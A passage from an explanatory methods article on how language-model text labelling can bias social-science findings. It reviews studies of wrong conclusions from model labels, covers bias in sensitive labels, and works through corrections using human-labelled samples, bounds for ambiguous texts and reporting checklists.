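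The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result, including those from Gemma 3 27B, which matched the jury on 97.1% of ContentBench's posts. The reversal is not strong evidence of model error, because the category itself may have been unclear. Crowd workers had set the original labels, and any two coders, human or model, disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the news items.

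Checking that several models agree is only a partial safeguard. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) includes one reanalysis in which the choice of model changed the direction of the result. In another, the choice made little difference because the models made similar errors, and the generative models all overestimated the effect.

### How often models led to the wrong conclusion

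Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of this problem. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science research and had 18 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, code the texts with five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels.

Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each a comparison between two groups. One was whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half the groupings came from information in the original data, such as the author's sex, and the rest from keywords, such as whether a tweet contained "Trump". They ran each comparison with the existing labels, which came mostly from people, and again with each model's labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it differed in statistical significance or direction from the one based on the existing labels.

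Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the strongest models and about half with the smallest. Random labels would have given 53%.

The errors were of several types, and the model in the sociologist's example, which finds 95% of the sarcasm about psychology and 75% of the sarcasm about physics, could commit all of them:

| Error | What happens | True shares (psychology, physics) | Reported shares |
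|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | A difference appears where there is none | 10.0%, 10.0% | 9.5%, 7.5% |
| Type II | A real difference disappears | 10.0%, 12.5% | 9.5%, 9.4% |
| Type S | A real difference changes direction | 9.5%, 10.5% | 9.0%, 7.9% |
| Type M | A real difference has the wrong size | 12.0%, 10.0% | 11.4%, 7.5% |

GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where the existing labels showed none. Where the labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The 31% error rate is the average of the 26% and the combined 36%, so it gives equal weight to false findings and to missed or reversed ones. It doesn't include errors in the size of a difference. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

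For two models that appear in both studies, a higher ContentBench score did not mean fewer wrong conclusions. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o-mini are 42.6 points apart on ContentBench, but both led to wrong conclusions for about 33% of hypotheses. Even labels that scored highly on the task itself could lead to wrong conclusions. On a task that asked whether tweets by members of the US Congress were about politics, some labels reached an F1 of 0.96 but still gave the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

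Results near the significance threshold were most at risk. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06, changing a few labels can lower it to 0.04 and produce a false positive. Close to the threshold, the rate of such errors approached 70%. Some of these errors hardly matter, because p-values of 0.06 and 0.04 represent almost the same evidence. But errors were also common far from the threshold, where a few changed labels can't explain them.

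Baumann and colleagues built a statistical model to predict wrong conclusions, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Of that explained variation, 57% came from whether the original comparison was significant, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the threshold and 8% from the coder's F1. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included worked examples together contributed about 0.1%, though a better prompt could also have helped indirectly by raising the F1.

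No style of prompt was reliably safer, but wording could still affect the findings. A dishonest researcher could have tried different models and prompts, reported only one combination, and produced a significant difference in 94% of the comparisons where the existing labels showed none. Choosing from only the seven best models would still have made this possible in 70% of them.

The study is an imperfect guide to current practice. It treats the existing labels as free of error, although many of the texts had only one human coder. The models had at most 20 tokens for an answer, so they could not reason first, and all of them are now old. However, Baumann and colleagues dropped texts whose coders disagreed, so ambiguous texts explain less of the problem than they would in an ordinary project.

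### Tests with models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study with newer models. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, ran a much smaller test on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, using two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, the models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when the public had no access to such tools. In the other, they judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of consecutive food diary days, during which nobody had tried to change what people ate.

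On the peer reviews, the errors depended heavily on the model and the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given ten at a time. The five newest models never labelled more than 2% as AI-written in any set-up. This is encouraging, but the task is simple, and because all the reviews come from one group, the results can't show whether errors differ between groups.

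Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their whole plan in advance, including the prompt, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This prevents researchers from tuning the prompt to the model, because the model doesn't exist yet. The average wait for a suitable model would have been about two weeks. On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared with the next model.

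The food diaries are weaker evidence for the proposal. Of 44 false effects, 32 disappeared, but Thomas and colleagues counted an effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Coin flips for 100 pairs would reach 53% almost a third of the time, so many of these effects probably came from chance and would have disappeared anyway. Only two results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance.

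Their plan would stop a researcher from choosing a prompt for the result it gives. It would not correct a model's own bias, because the next model might also miss more sarcasm about physics than about psychology.

### Models that avoid or overuse sensitive labels

Some labelling errors depend on how unpleasant the label is. Social-desirability bias is a tendency to give answers that seem acceptable even when they are less accurate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested for this bias in three open-weight models, each with 7 billion parameters, using six collections of labelled tweets and four prompts. The table shows results for two of the collections with the plainest prompt.

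| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Reported share of hate speech (human labels: 43.0%) | Reported share opposed to abortion (human labels: 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |

Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hateful. Zephyr tended to under-report offensive language, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. All three models used the neutral label too often for tweets about abortion, which made opinion look far more moderate than it was.

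No prompt fixed these problems for every model. An instruction about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure for opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%. Allowing brief reasoning raised it to 53.9%, which was the best result of any model but still 13.6 points too low.

Zephyr's share of hate speech was exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out:

reported share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

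0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.43

With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of posts as hateful in a forum where 10% were, and 55% in a forum where 70% were. A researcher who had checked only the overall share would then report a gap of 27 percentage points between the forums when the true gap was 60.

Kotte also tested irony. Qwen2.5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.746 on those tweets and Mistral 0.624, although Mistral scored 27 points higher on ContentBench.

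The audit shows that an acceptable overall figure can hide large errors in both directions, but it doesn't establish that social desirability caused them. Kotte counts both too few and too many harmful labels as signs of social desirability, so almost any lopsided error would fit. The three models also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, and they are small and dated.

### Correcting the results with a human-labelled sample

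Researchers can correct a biased result without relabelling every text. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami, Hinck and colleagues introduced design-based supervised learning. In this method, people label a random sample of the texts, and the researchers use the model's errors in that sample to correct the estimate for the whole collection.

In its simplest form, every post outside the sample keeps the model's label, written as 1 for sarcastic and 0 for anything else. A post in the sample gets a corrected value:

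corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ π

Here π is the probability that a post entered the sample. If the sociologist has people label 1,000 random posts from each field, π is 1,000 ÷ 25,000, or 0.04. Each error in the sample then represents 25 errors in the collection.

The sample of physics posts should contain about 100 sarcastic ones, of which the model missed 25. For each of those, the human label is 1 and the model's label is 0, so the correction adds 25 posts. In the psychology sample, the model missed about five. The corrected totals are:

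physics: 1,875 + 25 × 25 = 2,500 posts, or 10%

psychology: 2,375 + 5 × 25 = 2,500 posts, or 10%

The false difference has gone. In practice, the sample might contain 20 or 30 missed jokes about physics instead of exactly 25, so the corrected estimate is less precise than the uncorrected one appeared to be. The standard error of a corrected share is approximately:

√([p(1 − p) + e(1 − π) ÷ π] ÷ n)

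where p is the true share, e is the share of posts the model mislabels and n is the number of posts. This gives 0.53 percentage points for physics and 0.29 for psychology, or 0.60 for the difference between them. The table compares this with the alternatives, including how often each would detect a real difference of one point.

| Labels used | Difference reported when there is none, on average | Standard error | Chance of detecting a real one-point difference |
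|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 2.0 points | 0.25 points | Not meaningful, because of the bias |
| 2,000 human labels only | 0 | 1.34 points | 12% |
| Model's labels, corrected with 2,000 human labels | 0 | 0.60 points | 38% |
| Human labels for all 50,000 posts | 0 | 0.27 points | 96% |

The correction is as precise here as about 10,000 human labels alone. Labelling 2,000 posts would take one person about 33 hours. But the study would still miss most real differences of one point, which it could detect if people labelled every post.

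The full method can train a statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information about each text, rather than using the language model's label directly. This may reduce the errors that need correcting. Each prediction comes from a statistical model trained on other parts of the human-labelled sample. The method works however biased the language model is, but a more accurate language model gives a more precise result.

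Egami and colleagues tested the correction on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, an older model was 77.6% accurate, and the 95% confidence interval from its uncorrected labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected interval contained the true share 96% of the time, and the typical error was 14% smaller than with the human labels alone. On a hate speech task where the model was only 36% accurate, the correction was hardly better than using the human labels alone.

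The method only works if every text has some chance of entering the human sample and researchers know that chance, so they can't just pick the texts that look interesting. The full collection also has to be available when they draw the sample, so a correction based on posts from 2025 may not hold for posts from 2026. The human labels have to be right too, because the method treats every mismatch as the model's mistake.

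Correcting for labelling errors reduces false positives but increases missed effects. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, uncorrected labels gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases, even when the researchers replaced some of the labels with human ones. Correction sharply reduced this rate but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* reports the same trade-off. Correction removed the bias in every case but widened the intervals when the human sample was small.

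Baumann and colleagues found that using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any method that used a model. In the sociologist's example, however, correction clearly beats human labels alone. The results probably differ because most of Baumann's collections had fewer than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels already covered a good part of each, and the models made more errors than the one in the example. A team with 2,000 texts should probably have people code half of them and not use a model, while a team with 50,000 texts and an accurate model has much more to gain from correction.

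### When a text has no single correct label

When two careful people could reasonably disagree about a post, design-based supervised learning can't determine which label is right. Its correction reproduces the reading of whoever coded the sample. The range that Nakamura and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it runs from counting none of the ambiguous posts as sarcastic to counting all of them.

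For each text, let A be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear, and let Y be the label, with 1 for sarcastic. The true share then lies between:

lowest share = average of (1 − A) × Y

highest share = average of (1 − A) × Y + A

The limits of a difference between two groups come from pairing the lowest possible share in one group with the highest possible share in the other. Suppose 12% of the psychology posts and 8% of the physics posts are clearly sarcastic, and another 2% in each field are ambiguous. The sarcastic share is then 12% to 14% in psychology and 8% to 10% in physics, a difference of 2 to 6 points, so psychology attracts more sarcasm however the ambiguous posts are labelled. If 5% were ambiguous in each field, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 9 points, and the study could not establish which field attracts more.

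Nobody has to read the whole collection to find the ambiguous posts. Several models label everything, and the researchers provisionally treat posts on which the models disagree as ambiguous. People then judge a random sample, and the researchers correct the provisional figure in the same way as Egami and colleagues correct labels. Suppose the models disagree on 1,000 of 25,000 posts, and people check a random 1,000. They find ten ambiguous posts on which the models agreed and five clear posts on which the models disagreed. Each post in the sample stands for 25, so the estimate is:

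1,000 + 25 × (10 − 5) = 1,125 ambiguous posts, or 4.5%

The human check matters because models share errors and may all confidently label a post that people would disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a post ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative reading remains. Marking too few posts as ambiguous can make the range misleadingly narrow, which is worse than making it too wide by marking too many.

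The range may be too wide to be useful if ambiguity is common. The basic version also leaves out sampling error and assumes that the labels on clear posts are correct. It would therefore not account for errors on the 625 physics jokes in the sociologist's example if people found them obvious and every model missed them. A careful study may need both the correction for mistakes on clear posts and the range for posts open to more than one reading.

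### What a study should do and report

The human-labelled sample must be large enough to reveal differences between groups. If the sociologist checked only 100 random posts from each field, the sample would contain about 20 sarcastic posts, and the model would miss about three of them. The model's accuracy would be 98.5%, but all three errors could easily fall in one field by chance. With 1,000 posts from each field, the sociologist would see about five missed sarcastic posts about psychology and 25 about physics, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. For a rare category, the sample must be larger still, or include extra posts that the model labelled sarcastic, with their higher chance of selection recorded.

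Reporting standards now cover much of this. The broadest is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026). Its 14 main items are those that more than two thirds of 80 experts voted for in the final round.

Under the checklist, researchers should report the exact model version and prompt, the date of access, the settings and the code. The version and date are especially important because providers withdraw models. The template, *GUIDE-LLM*, adds that researchers should describe how they revised the prompt and whether they did so after seeing results. For human checks, it recommends reporting who the coders were, whether they worked independently, how the researchers chose the texts, how well the coders agreed and how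 they resolved disagreements.

The checklist doesn't explicitly include the number of texts people checked, although readers can't judge the check without it. Possible differences in the model's performance across groups are only an optional item, because that item didn't get enough votes. This is a serious omission for studies that compare groups. A paper could complete all 14 main items without reporting that its model found 95% of the sarcasm in one group and 75% in the other.

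Other guides cover particular points in more detail. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has a checklist specifically for coding with models, and quick tests such as rewording the prompt or reordering the items to see whether the labels change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for Python and R users, includes methods for accounting for labelling errors in the final analysis.

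The sociologist could give a full report in one paragraph. It would name the model version and the dates of use, link to the prompt and codebook, and mention any other models or prompts the sociologist tried. It would say that two people independently coded 1,000 random posts from each field without seeing the model's labels, and give their rate of agreement. It would give the model's recall and false-alarm rate separately for psychology and physics. Finally, it would report both the uncorrected difference of 2.0 points and the corrected difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.2).
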